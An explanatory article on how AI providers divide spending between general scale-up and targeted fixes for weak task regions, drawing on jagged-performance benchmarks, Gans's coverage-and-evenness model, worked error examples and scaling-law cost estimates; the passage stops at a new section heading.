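# Broader coverage or fewer weak spots: how AI providers divide their effort between general scale-up and targeted fixes

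## Uneven performance and the two ways to improve it

AI providers, the companies that build AI systems and offer them to users, sell one product for an enormous range of tasks, and it performs better on some than on others. A large language model (LLM), a program that learns from a huge body of text and images to produce fitting continuations, can write working software but still miscount the objects in a photograph. A provider can reduce such failures by improving the whole system, chiefly by training a larger model on more data with more computing power, which it expects to reduce errors on nearly all tasks. It can also identify the kinds of task on which the system does badly and work on those alone. Because money, computing power and engineers' time are limited, every provider ends up dividing them between the two approaches, whether or not it does so deliberately.

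### Jagged performance

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), published by Google DeepMind researchers in November 2026, tests 18 models on 544 elementary prompts. A model has to, for instance, count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them, or list the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. Kelly and colleagues contrast failures on these prompts with recent LLM achievements, including gold-medal performance at the world finals of university programming and computer-checked, AI-assisted progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

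The prompts come in families of four close variants. A model attempts each variant four times and passes the family only if all sixteen answers are correct. The five best models got 96% to 98% of prompts right on a single try but passed only 85.8% of families on average. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first, getting 97.8% of prompts right on a single try and passing 92.4% of families.

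Astra's two scores together show that its errors are concentrated in a few families. About one in 45 of its answers was wrong. If those errors fell at random, it would get sixteen in a row right in only about 70% of families, but it did so in 92.4%. Errors also cluster by type, with Kelly and colleagues attributing 73% of wrong answers across the models to visual perception.

The exam is a poor guide to how often models fail in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong. People made mistakes too. Faisal reports that human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, which is below Astra's score. Where the models make errors is odder than how many they make.

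Performance is also uneven within hard subjects. A few days after OpenAI announced solutions to ten major problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) called the results extraordinarily impressive in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, but he doubted that LLMs were better than all humans at every aspect of mathematics. If they were, he reasoned, they would have produced a flood of results, given their speed. He could not say precisely which kinds of problems suit LLMs, and he expected his observations, from early August 2026, to become outdated quickly.

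The word "jagged" for this pattern goes back to *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, a Harvard Business School working paper from September 2023. In it, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues used "jagged technological frontier" for the line between tasks that AI does easily and tasks that look about as difficult but are beyond it. They ran an experiment with 758 Boston Consulting Group consultants, some working with OpenAI's GPT-4 and some without. On product and marketing tasks inside the frontier, the consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks, worked about 25% faster and produced work of 40% higher quality.

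Dell'Acqua and colleagues also gave the consultants a business case designed to be one the model would get wrong, which required combining a spreadsheet with interview notes. The right answer was reached by 84.5% of the consultants without AI, against 60.0% and 70.6% in the two groups with it. GPT-4 is long out of date, but the result still matters because the consultants evidently could not tell from looking at the task that the model's help would make them less likely to get it right.

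The term "jagged intelligence" came a little later, from Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI. *Phrase* (O'Toole, 2026), a post to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, traces it to a message of 25 July 2024 in which Karpathy gave the example of a model that could not say whether 9.11 or 9.9 is larger. Ethan Mollick, who co-wrote the Harvard paper, replied three minutes later with a link to it, and Karpathy conceded that he might have come across the earlier phrase. *How 'jagged intelligence' can reframe the AI debate* (Metz, 2026) quotes Karpathy's remark about the successes and failures that "it's not always obvious which is which". People judge one another by extrapolation, so they assume that someone who can do long division can presumably compare two decimals. Melanie Mitchell argues in *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review, that this inference is often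 sound for humans but fails for AI.

### How a model is made, and where money can go

Models perform unevenly partly because of how they learn. *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities* (Bhatia, 2026) illustrates this with a simple case, the 15 puzzle, in which the player slides numbered tiles into order on a grid. Bhatia scrambled a million boards at random, used an algorithm to solve them, and wrote the boards and solutions as strings of symbols. He then trained a small model, of the same type as the one behind ChatGPT, to predict the next symbol. The model solved all but two of 3,000 new boards. But when given a board one move from completion, it made a few wrong moves and then tried to slide a tile that could not move. It had assigned its opening mistakes a probability of over 97%.

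The reason is in the training data. Only about one random board in three million is within twenty moves of the solution, so a training set of a million boards would contain many hard puzzles but probably no easy ones.

Suppose somebody sold this puzzle solver and wanted to fix its weakness on easy boards. Another million random boards would probably include no easy ones, and getting a thousand easy boards by chance would take about three billion random ones. A short program could generate a thousand easy boards directly. An AI company has the same two options, adding data of every kind or adding data for a specific weakness, but this example exaggerates the difference between them. Real training data are less lopsided, and a large model carries over more from one kind of task to another, so adding data of every kind should help a real system's weak spots more than it would help the puzzle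 solver's.

A commercial system gets its abilities in several stages, and a provider can spend money at each.

*Pretraining* is the first and broadest. The model learns to predict a very large body of data piece by piece, much as Bhatia's model learned to predict moves. The model tends to be weak where the data are thin. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note this weakness in languages that are less common in the training data.

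*Post-training* follows pretraining and uses examples, people's preferences between answers, or tasks that a person or a program grades. It shapes what the pretrained model does and may account for some of the present unevenness. Lee (2026), in *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, argues that models have advanced fastest in programming, mathematics and cybersecurity because companies can reproduce much of that work inside a training environment. For example, a computer can check a proof written in the formal language Lean, so a model can practise on an enormous number of problems without a human marker. Nobody can simulate a lawyer's clients or an architect's building site nearly as well, and Lee sees much less change in those professions.

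After training, the provider can still add retrieval and tools to the system around the model. With *retrieval*, the system looks up documents relevant to each question and gives them to the model. *Tools* are programs the model can call, such as a calculator or a search engine. The provider can also let the model compute for longer before it answers, though Kelly and colleagues found that this helped far less on their picture questions than on text.

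Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. They add that recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when the system is used. Larger pretraining runs also still help.

Spending is targeted when a provider has chosen a particular kind of task to improve, and general when it hasn't. Either kind can happen during pretraining or afterwards. For example, a provider that buys text in a neglected language for its next pretraining run is targeting a weak spot, while one that uses post-training to make its model reason at greater length on all sorts of problems is making a general improvement.

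### The terms

A *task region* is a set of similar tasks on which a system's error rate is roughly the same. For Bhatia's model, nearly finished boards form one region and well-scrambled boards form another. Regions need not match the categories people would choose, so a provider has to discover them from the errors.

*Coverage* is how densely a system's competence fills the space of tasks, and *evenness* is how little that competence varies between regions of the space. The economist Joshua Gans separates the two formally in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), where he writes coverage as λ and evenness, which he calls "regularity", as r. Two systems can have the same coverage but differ in evenness if one is mediocre throughout and the other is excellent in most regions and hopeless in a few.

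A *failure cluster* is a group of similar tasks on which the provider knows that the system fails unusually often. The definition includes this knowledge because a provider can't target a weakness that nobody has noticed. Providers pay for this knowledge. For example, alongside its exam, Google opened a public contest for everyday questions that current models still get wrong, with $50,000 in prizes. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) describes the prizes as merchandise, not cash.

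*General scale-up* is spending to improve the whole system, chiefly through larger pretraining runs. A *targeted fix* is spending on data, post-training, retrieval or tools to improve a weak region the provider has chosen. General scale-up mainly raises coverage and targeted fixes mainly raise evenness, but many projects do some of both. For example, a better search index may help with every question but help most with obscure ones.

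*Exposure* is the share of a user's tasks that fall in a given region, so it depends on the user, not the system. Someone who shuffles the 15 puzzle thoroughly will almost never get an easy board, so Bhatia's model would work almost perfectly for them, but it would be useless to a child working through beginners' boards.

### A worked example

A hypothetical system gets 5% of tasks wrong in its strong region and 40% wrong in its weak region. The average user brings 90% of their tasks to the strong region and 10% to the weak one. Out of 1,000 tasks, 45 go wrong in the strong region and 40 in the weak one, for a mean error rate of 8.5%. Nearly half of the errors therefore come from the weak region, which receives a tenth of the tasks.

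The provider can afford one project. A general scale-up would cut every error rate by a fifth, to 4% and 32%, and bring the mean error down to 6.8%. A targeted fix would halve the weak region's error to 20%, leave the strong region alone, and bring the mean down to 6.5%. At equal cost the targeted fix is slightly better for the average user. Users are not all average, though, and the ranking changes with exposure:

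| Share of the user's tasks in the weak region | Errors per 1,000 tasks now | After general scale-up | After the targeted fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 57 | 46 | 53 |
| 10% | 85 | 68 | 65 |
| 50% | 225 | 180 | 125 |

The fix helps users more than the scale-up does if more than one in thirteen of their tasks (about 8%) fall in the weak region. Below that share, the scale-up helps more. A provider whose customers mostly have about 2% of their tasks there would be right to leave the weak region alone for now, even if people post embarrassing failures online.

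Cost can also reverse the ranking. For the average user, the fix removes 20 errors per 1,000 tasks and the scale-up removes 17, so the fix is better value only if it costs less than about 18% more than the scale-up. The example also assumes that the fix does no damage elsewhere, but updates to a model can cause *regressions*, tasks that the system handled before the update and fails after it. If the fix raised the strong region's error from 5% to a little over 5.3%, it would lose its advantage over the scale-up.

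If the provider has money for two projects at the same price, it should do one round of scale-up and one of the fix. That would bring the mean error to 5.2%, compared with about 5.4% for two rounds of scale-up and 5.5% for two rounds of the fix, because a second round of the same project removes only half as much error as the first. The result depends on the numbers chosen, but it is a reason to consider how to divide spending between the two rather than which is better in general.

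Real providers have to estimate everything that the example takes as given. To divide their budget sensibly, they need to know how much harm the weak regions do to users, which an average over test questions may understate, and how steeply the cost of each further improvement rises. The right division also depends on what scale-up does by itself. If larger models fix the weak regions anyway, a provider could wait. If they do not, it has to find the failure clusters, decide which to tackle first, and choose between more training and additions such as retrieval, each of which can break things that used to work. A larger model may also make today's fix worthless, in which case the two kinds of spending are *substitutes*, meaning that more of one lowers the return on the other. They may instead be *complements*, where more of one raises the return on the other, and a provider that expected to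 save on fixes by scaling up would have more reason to pay for them.

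## How much weak regions matter to users

A provider usually judges its system by a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions with known answers. A benchmark's average gives some weight to every kind of question, but users may bring those kinds of questions in different proportions. Gans builds his model of coverage and evenness around this mismatch and concludes that users run into a system's weak regions more often than a plain average over regions suggests. His conclusion depends on how people spread their tasks, which usage data can check.

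### Error between known points

Gans places all tasks along a line, with similar tasks close together. The correct answer to each task is a number, and these answers follow a Brownian path along the line. This means that the difference between the answers to two tasks is random, with a mean of zero and a variance equal to the distance between them. Nearby tasks therefore tend to have similar answers, but even a small step can change the answer noticeably. Gans chose Brownian motion for its simple formulas and does not claim that real answers follow it.

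The system has the correct answer at scattered points. In the basic version, these points fall independently and at random, with an average of λ per unit of length, so λ measures coverage. For a task between two known points, the system estimates the answer by drawing a straight line between the two known answers. This estimate minimizes the expected squared error, given all the answers the system has.

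Suppose the known points are a distance X apart and the task is a distance d from the left one. The expected squared error is

d(X − d)/X.

This is zero at both ends of the gap and reaches X/4 in the middle. If the task is equally likely to be anywhere in the gap, d has a mean of X/2 and d² has a mean of X²/3. The mean error in the gap is therefore

(X · X/2 − X²/3)/X = X/6.

A gap four times as long has four times the mean error because answers are modeled as a Brownian path. If answers changed more smoothly from task to task, error would rise faster than the length of the gap, and long gaps would matter more.

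### Why users land in long gaps

Gans next assumes that tasks arrive uniformly along the line, so a gap of length 8 receives four times as many tasks as a gap of length 2. Statisticians call this length bias, or the inspection paradox. For example, more bus passengers arrive during the long intervals between buses than during the short ones, so the typical passenger encounters a longer interval than the timetable's average.

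Write E[X] for the average gap length when every gap counts once. If gaps count in proportion to their length instead, the average becomes E[X²]/E[X]. The plain average E[X] is 1/λ. The average of the squares is the square of the average plus the variance, which comes to (1 + CV²)/λ². Here CV is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the gap lengths divided by their mean. The gap around a user's task therefore has an average length of (1 + CV²)/λ, and dividing by six gives the mean error that users experience:

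(1 + CV²)/(6λ).

Coverage and evenness enter this formula separately. Adding known points raises λ, and spacing them more evenly lowers CV. Gans defines a regularity index r = 1 − CV, which is 1 when the points are perfectly evenly spaced and 0 when they are scattered at random.

When the points are scattered randomly, CV is 1 and the mean error is 1/(3λ). The same number of evenly spaced points would halve the mean error to 1/(6λ). A benchmark that tested every gap equally would also give 1/(6λ), because it would average X/6 over the gaps. Under these assumptions, the benchmark understates users' mean error by a factor of two.

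In the model, general scale-up raises λ. It can't make the system worse anywhere, because a new point either narrows the gap around a task or leaves it unchanged. But it doesn't make randomly scattered points more evenly spaced. The mean and standard deviation of their gaps are both 1/λ, so CV is 1 for any λ. Doubling λ halves both users' error and the benchmark's error, so users' error remains twice the benchmark's.

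### Where one more known point helps

Gans illustrates the model with a bridge whose pylons stand for known points. Its spans alternate between 2 and 8 metres. An engineer who averages the spans gets 5 metres, but somebody walking across spends a fifth of the distance on short spans and four fifths on long ones, so the average length of the span underfoot is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. The formula gives the same result, since the standard deviation is 3, the CV is 3/5 = 0.6, and 5 × (1 + 0.6²) = 6.8.

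Now let a builder add pylons, always in the middle of a span:

| New pylons per 10 metres | Resulting spans | Average, each span counted once | Average as walked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2, 8 | 5.0 | 6.8 |
| One in the short span | 1, 1, 8 | 3.3 | 6.6 |
| One in the long span | 2, 4, 4 | 3.3 | 3.6 |
| One in each span | 1, 1, 4, 4 | 2.5 | 3.4 |

A benchmark that counts spans equally gives the same score whether a pylon is added to the short span or the long one. But the walker gains sixteen times as much from a pylon in the long span, which cuts the average by 3.2 metres, compared with 0.2 for one in the short span. Adding a pylon to each span amounts to uniform scaling, because it halves every span and leaves the CV at 0.6. Nearly all of the benefit then comes from the pylon in the long span.

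Proposition 8 in Gans's paper generalises this. On a line of length L, a new point that divides a gap of length X into αX and (1 − α)X lowers users' mean error by

α(1 − α)X²/(3L).

The gain from adding a known point to a gap of length X is greatest when the point is in the middle (α = 1/2), and it grows with X². It grows with the square because a new point reduces error more in a longer gap, and because more tasks fall in that gap. The next known point should therefore go in the middle of the longest gap.

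That rule is for adding one pylon at a time, and a builder with two pylons can do better by planning both together. Applying the rule twice gives spans of 2, 2, 2 and 4 metres, which average 2.8 metres over the distance walked. Dividing the long span into thirds lowers that average to 2.5 metres.

The bridge example somewhat overstates the advantage of targeting, because an untargeted pylon would also tend to land in the long span. A pylon placed at random along the ten metres would land there four times out of five. On average, it would lower the walker's figure to about 5.1, a little over half the benefit of the best placement. Gans's scale-up reaches the large gaps fairly often by chance, but real scale-up may not, as Bhatia's puzzle solver suggests.

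Random growth doesn't always preserve CV either. Doubling the number of pylons by scattering new ones at random would bring the walker's average to about 4.4 metres, compared with 3.4 for uniform scaling, and raise CV from 0.6 to about 0.86. CV would rise because the old pylons were more evenly spaced than random ones, so random additions make the overall spacing less even. Similarly, a provider that has already evened out its coverage may lose some of that evenness as it scales up, unless it keeps making targeted fixes.

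### When people do not use the whole space evenly

The assumption that tasks arrive uniformly is a strong one. There is no natural measure of distance between tasks, and people don't ask evenly about everything they could. They may mostly ask about things that are common in the training data, since people tend to write about what they often do. If so, fewer of their tasks would fall in the long gaps than the model implies.

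The revised version of the paper, *Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026), published by the US National Bureau of Economic Research, allows for this. Gans compares deployment loss, the average loss on an organisation's own tasks, with the loss on a benchmark. He finds that deployment loss is larger exactly when the system does worst on the tasks the organisation uses it for most.

One can write this as a difference in weights times error. Let region i have error rate eᵢ, and let it account for a share uᵢ of the organisation's tasks and a share bᵢ of the benchmark's questions. Then

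deployment loss − benchmark loss = Σ (uᵢ − bᵢ)eᵢ.

Both sets of shares add up to one, so the differences between them add up to zero. When each difference is multiplied by the error in its region, the total is positive if error tends to be higher where the benchmark has too few questions, and negative if error tends to be lower there.

The hypothetical system described earlier fails on 5% of tasks in its strong region and 40% in its weak one, so its error rate is 22.5% on a benchmark that draws half of its questions from each. A firm with 80% of its tasks in the weak region sees errors on 33% of them, which is (0.2 − 0.5) × 5 + (0.8 − 0.5) × 40 = 10.5 percentage points above the benchmark rate. A firm with only 10% of its tasks there sees errors on 8.5%, a difference of (0.9 − 0.5) × 5 + (0.1 − 0.5) × 40 = −14 points.

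"Uses most" has to mean uses most relative to the benchmark's mix of questions. If the benchmark took 2% of its questions from the weak region, its loss would be 5.7%. The firm with 10% of its tasks there would have a loss of 8.5%, which is 2.8 points worse, even though 90% of its work is in the strong region.

It might seem that length bias would disappear if people's tasks simply followed the training data. In Gans's one-dimensional model it would not. Imagine a line 100 units long with 100 known points, 90 of them scattered at random over one quarter of the line and 10 over the other three quarters. The average gap is about 1 unit. What users experience depends on how many of their tasks fall in the sparse part:

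| Share of tasks in the sparse part | Average gap around a user's task |
|---|---|
| 75% (spread evenly over the line) | 11.4 |
| 10% (spread like the known points) | 2.0 |
| 3% | 1.0 |
| 1% | 0.7 |

Even when tasks are distributed exactly like the known points, users experience gaps twice as long as the average, because within each part of the line their tasks land more often in the longer gaps. The bias reverses only if tasks are considerably more concentrated than the known points. Here the sparse part has a tenth of the known points and would have to receive less than about 3% of the tasks.

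Even if users' tasks fell mostly in short gaps, the best gap to fix might not change. If a share u of all tasks falls evenly within a gap of length X, halving the gap lowers users' mean error by uX/12. The provider should therefore choose the gap with the largest product of use and length. Suppose people did 80% of their walking on the bridge's short spans. Their average would be 3.2 metres, well below the engineer's average of 5 metres, but a new pylon would still lower their average by as much in a long span as in a short one.

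### What usage data show

Evidence is mixed on whether AI does worst at the tasks people use it for most, partly because benchmarks differ so much.

Anthropic (2026) sampled a million conversations with its model Claude on its consumer service, Claude.ai, from one week of November 2025. Claude itself sorted the conversations and judged whether each task had succeeded. Coding-related tasks were the largest category, at 34%. The success rate was 67% overall, 61% for a group of requests about developing software, and 78% for a group about managing everyday life. Businesses that connect their own programs to Claude used it even more for coding, and their overall success rate was 49%. That rate may be lower partly because the business data contained only single exchanges, with no chance for a user to correct the model and try again.

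From these numbers, the sign appears to be positive, since the most common use has a below-average success rate. But the difference is small, and a different benchmark could reverse it. If all coding tasks succeeded 61% of the time, everything else would succeed about 70% of the time. The failure rate would then be about 30% on a benchmark that gave coding 5% of its weight and 34.5% on one that gave it half, compared with 33% in actual use.

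Claude's failures at coding may reflect harder tasks rather than sparse knowledge. Claude estimated that a professional would need 3.3 hours for the average software request and 1.8 hours for the average personal one, and Anthropic found that success fell as tasks got longer. People probably bring harder work to an AI system in areas where they already find it useful. A region can therefore have a high failure rate despite excellent coverage. Gans's model does not capture this because it has no separate measure of difficulty.

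Anthropic claims only that its measures are directionally accurate, and the data predate the release of its Claude Opus 4.5 model. The mix of tasks people use Claude for also changes over time. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) found that the ten most common tasks made up 24% of Claude.ai conversations in November but a smaller share by February.

OpenAI's figures on factual errors suggest a gap in the opposite direction, with higher error rates on a benchmark than in real use. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* reports at least one major incorrect claim in 4.8% of real ChatGPT responses from gpt-5-thinking and 22.0% of those from the older o3. On SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions, OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* reports error rates of 26% for gpt-5-thinking-mini, which declined to answer another 52% of the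 questions, and 75% for o4-mini. The two sets of figures aren't directly comparable, because the models are different and those in the traffic chart could search the web. But benchmark error rates would be expected to be higher if test-makers look for questions that models get wrong.

A test made of known failures will normally overstate the errors that users see. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August update*, from August 2026, describes a set of conversations about prohibited content that the company assembled from cases its models had not yet handled well. OpenAI warns that the resulting error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". It had introduced such tests because its models were passing an earlier set almost perfectly, as its *GPT-5* system card explains. An almost perfect score can only understate the errors that users see, by a little or a lot.

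General benchmarks don't consistently reflect how people use models either. Gans points out that BIG-bench, a collection of 204 tasks, counts each task equally even though many are deliberately unusual. Chatbot Arena, where people compare models' answers to prompts they wrote themselves, comes closer to the mix of tasks in real use. *Toward Agent Benchmarks That Reflect Human Work* reports on research by Zora Z. Wang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, who matched examples from benchmarks for AI agents to US labour statistics. They found that the effort benchmark-makers devote to a sector doesn't match the number of people who work in it.

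An organisation can correct for this if providers publish scores by task category, as Gans recommends. It multiplies each category's score by the category's share of its own work and adds up the results. Usage logs are the obvious source for those shares, but they undercount tasks that people stopped bringing after bad results. Gans considers a user who can tell where the system is unreliable and uses it only where that is worthwhile. In the bridge example, this user crosses the 2-metre spans and refuses the 8-metre ones. Their logs would show no long gaps, even though they go without whatever help a better system could have given them there. If the provider then fixed the weak region, they would gain nothing until they tried the system there again.

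### Very long gaps and costly errors

The formula for users' mean error works only if the squares of the gap lengths have a finite average. That fails for some *heavy-tailed* distributions, in which extremely long gaps are rare but not rare enough to ignore. Gans's example is the Pareto distribution, where the share of gaps longer than x falls in proportion to 1/xᵃ, so a smaller exponent a means a heavier tail. For a above 2, the ratio between the gap that users experience and the average gap is

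(a − 1)²/(a(a − 2)).

For a Pareto tail with exponent a, the ratio is 1.33 when a is 3, 1.8 when a is 2.5 and about 5.8 when a is 2.1. Random scatter gives a ratio of 2, so a Pareto tail is worse only if a is below about 2.4. When a is greater than 1 and at most 2, the ratio is infinite even though the average gap is finite.

No finite set of tasks has an infinite mean error, but the result implies that in practice a few enormous gaps would account for most of the error, and that estimates would tend to keep rising as testers covered more tasks. A small benchmark would probably miss the gaps that matter most. Gans largely sets this case aside, since his index r does not go below random scatter, and he has no data on how heavy the tail is for real systems.

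Long gaps can matter a lot even without a heavy tail, if large errors harm users disproportionately. A lawyer loses a few minutes fixing a slightly wrong paragraph but may lose the client after filing an invented precedent. Gans represents this by adding a penalty proportional to the square of the local error. The average squared error is ΣX³/(30L), so each gap counts by the cube of its length. With random scatter, the users' average is three times what a gap-counting benchmark would show, compared with twice for the unsquared error.

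On the bridge, a pylon in the long span removes 74% of this extra harm, compared with 47% of the mean error, and a pylon in the short span removes about 1%. So two users can reasonably disagree about which of two systems is better. People who can easily check and correct the output should prefer the system with the lower mean error, while people with enough at stake should prefer the one with fewer very large errors.

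### More than one dimension

Real tasks differ in many ways at once, including language, length, subject and format. Gans suggests reading his line as a single direction of variation within one workflow. With more dimensions, the counterpart of a gap is a *Voronoi cell*, the region closer to one known point than to any other. A randomly chosen task still tends to land in a large cell. The average size of the cell it lands in is 1 + CV² times the average across all cells, where CV now describes cell sizes.

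For randomly scattered points, this multiplier is closer to 1 than it is for gaps on a line. Devroye, Györfi and colleagues (2015), in *On the measure of Voronoi cells*, worked it out for points drawn from any density, defining a cell's size as the probability that another draw from the same density falls inside it. As the number of points grows, the multiplier approaches 1.5 on a line, about 1.28 on a plane and about 1.18 in three dimensions. (It is 1.5 on a line, and not 2, because a cell there consists of half the gap on each side of a point, which averages out some of the variation.)

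In d dimensions the multiplier is at most 1 + 6(3/4)^(d/2), which for 50 dimensions is less than half a percent above 1. In *Asymptotic Properties of Random Voronoi Cells with Arbitrary Underlying Density*, Gibbs and Chen (2018) studied the cell that contains a given location, which corresponds to the cell a user's task falls in. They found that the limiting distribution of its size does not depend on the density either.

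So if tasks vary in many independent ways, random scatter alone does little to put users in unusually large cells, and there is little reason to expect the factor of two to hold for an LLM. The factor of two is more plausible for a narrow workflow whose tasks vary mainly in one or two respects.

A mismatch between use and coverage, by contrast, does not fade as dimensions are added. Both mathematical results exclude this mismatch by assuming that tasks and known points are drawn from the same density. If one part of the space has few known points for the number of tasks it receives, users will meet large cells there in any number of dimensions, at least when size is measured by volume. The error those cells cause is harder to determine. It depends on the distance to the nearest known points and on how quickly correct answers change between them, and Gans has no general formula for it beyond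 one dimension.

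## Why each further improvement costs more

In Gans's model, users' mean error is inversely proportional to the number of known points if the pattern of their spacing stays the same. A provider with 1,000 randomly scattered points can halve the error by buying another 1,000. The next 1,000 remove only a sixth of the original error, and the 1,000 after that a twelfth. So even if every point has the same price, each equal reduction in error costs more than the last. Economists call such a cost *convex*. General scale-up and targeted fixes both have convex costs over most of their range, though for different reasons.

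### The price of scale-up

Researchers usually measure progress in pretraining by *loss*, also called log-perplexity, on text that the model has not seen. Loss is the average, over every token (a word or part of a word) in that text, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). A loss of 0.9 means the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 41%, and a loss of 0.7 means about 50%.

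Text is partly unpredictable, so no model can bring its loss to zero. What remains above the floor is the *reducible loss*. A *scaling law* is a formula, fitted to a series of training runs, that relates loss to the resources used. A common form is

L(C) = E + kC^(−α),

where C is the computing power used in training (compute, for short), E is the floor, and k and α are constants. Halving the reducible loss takes 2^(1/α) times as much compute. If α is 0.1, that is 2¹⁰, or about 1,000 times. Halving it again takes another factor of 1,000, for a total of about a million. Ten times the compute removes only about 21% of the reducible loss.

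Early estimates of the exponent varied a good deal. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that loss fell with compute to the power −0.05. They fitted the whole loss, with no floor, and by their formula, halving it would take about a million times the compute. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind included a floor and estimated exponents of 0.34 for the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and 0.28 for the amount of data. Compute is roughly proportional to parameters times data, so if a developer balances the two well, the exponent for compute is 0.34 × 0.28/(0.34 + 0.28), or about 0.15. Halving the reducible loss would then take about 90 times the compute.

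Recent figures from Magic, a company that trains models to write code, show the same kind of curve. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports the loss of four models on three kinds of unseen text, in bits per byte:

| Approximate training compute (arithmetic operations) | Code | Research papers | Mathematical reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 0.246 | 0.527 | 0.890 |
| 10²² | 0.222 | 0.463 | 0.770 |
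| 10²³ | 0.202 | 0.407 | 0.647 |
| 10²⁴ | 0.194 | 0.383 | 0.587 |

The last step, from 10²³ to 10²⁴, improved all three the least. Magic puts the cost of the two largest runs at about $0.5 million and $4 million. If the 10²² run cost a tenth as much as the 10²³ run, each 0.001 of improvement on code cost about $22,000 on the step between them. On the last step, it cost about $440,000, or twenty times as much.

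### Moving along the curve and shifting it

A provider that trains a bigger model with the same methods has to spend more for each further gain. Finding better methods lowers the cost of reaching every level of performance. Magic estimates that its methods matched DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, a leading open model, on code with 48 times less compute than DeepSeek's methods used.

Better methods save more in some areas than in others. By Magic's figures, the saving relative to DeepSeek's model was 45 times on research papers and 127 times on mathematical reasoning. Relative to Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, it was 47 times on code but only 15 times on mathematics. A general improvement in method can therefore change how evenly a system performs across areas, as well as how well it performs overall.

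Both kinds of movement have been fast. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, finds that the training compute of frontier language models has been growing fivefold a year. For the shift, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, collects three estimates of how quickly the compute needed for a fixed result has fallen. They imply that it halves every six to eight months, which is roughly a threefold reduction each year. Using five times the compute three times as efficiently is equivalent to using 15 times the compute with the old methods. With α at 0.1, the reducible loss would halve every 2.6 years at this combined rate, compared with 4.3 years from extra compute alone.

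OpenAI's own losses show how hard it is to tell the two movements apart from outside. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, published them on 22 November 2026 and argued that developers should use loss as a shared measure for safety standards. The series covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all scored on the same unseen code from OpenAI's own codebase. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), from METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, fitted two straight lines to the series, leaving out an unreleased internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The ratio depends on the fitting method, and a Swedish news report, Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*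 (2026), gives METR's range as four to ten.

As Raschka notes, the chart shows loss over time, and he would like to see the same plot against training compute. Without that, readers can't tell whether each further improvement from pretraining still takes more compute than the last. They can't calculate the compute from the losses either, because nobody outside OpenAI knows the lowest achievable loss on this code. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the published curves, loss was 0.904 for GPT-4o and 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra. With α at 0.1 and unchanged methods, that fall would take about six times the compute if the lowest achievable loss were zero and about 80 times if it were 0.5.

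The break may also have a fairly mundane explanation. On LessWrong, gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of saved-up research and spare compute at once. On this reading, the company shifted its curve and moved along it in the same few months, and the recent slope partly reflects catching up. Loss fell by an average of about 0.057 a year between GPT-4o in May 2024 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. If gw is right, that average may be a better guide to the long-run pace than either of METR's slopes.

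The measurements could also mislead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's set of unseen code is small and that between GPT-4 and GPT-4o the company changed how it divides text into tokens, which the chart may not correct for. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, and it would be surprising if measurement alone produced such a large fall in 2026.

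Anthropic's figures point more clearly to better methods. 机器之心 reports that the company's loss, which it measures on different data, was 0.279 for three successive models between June 2024 and February 2025 and fell to 0.237 with Fable 5.2, its strongest released model. Yet most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ operations in training, often much less, which is a modest amount to explain their performance on its own. The research that shifts a curve is also expensive. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, who worked on the 2020 scaling laws, still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and post-training all need it.

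Loss is also an incomplete measure of what a provider gets for its money. Kaplan (2026) stresses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the part of post-training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from graded results. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the main example. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, but they score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of a general capability index. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores only 137. The reverse happened in 2026, when loss fell faster but, according to Techkoll, neither of the two capability indices METR examined showed a matching change in trend. So even if lowering loss is expensive, it doesn't directly follow that reducing user errors is too.

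### Fixing failures in order of frequency

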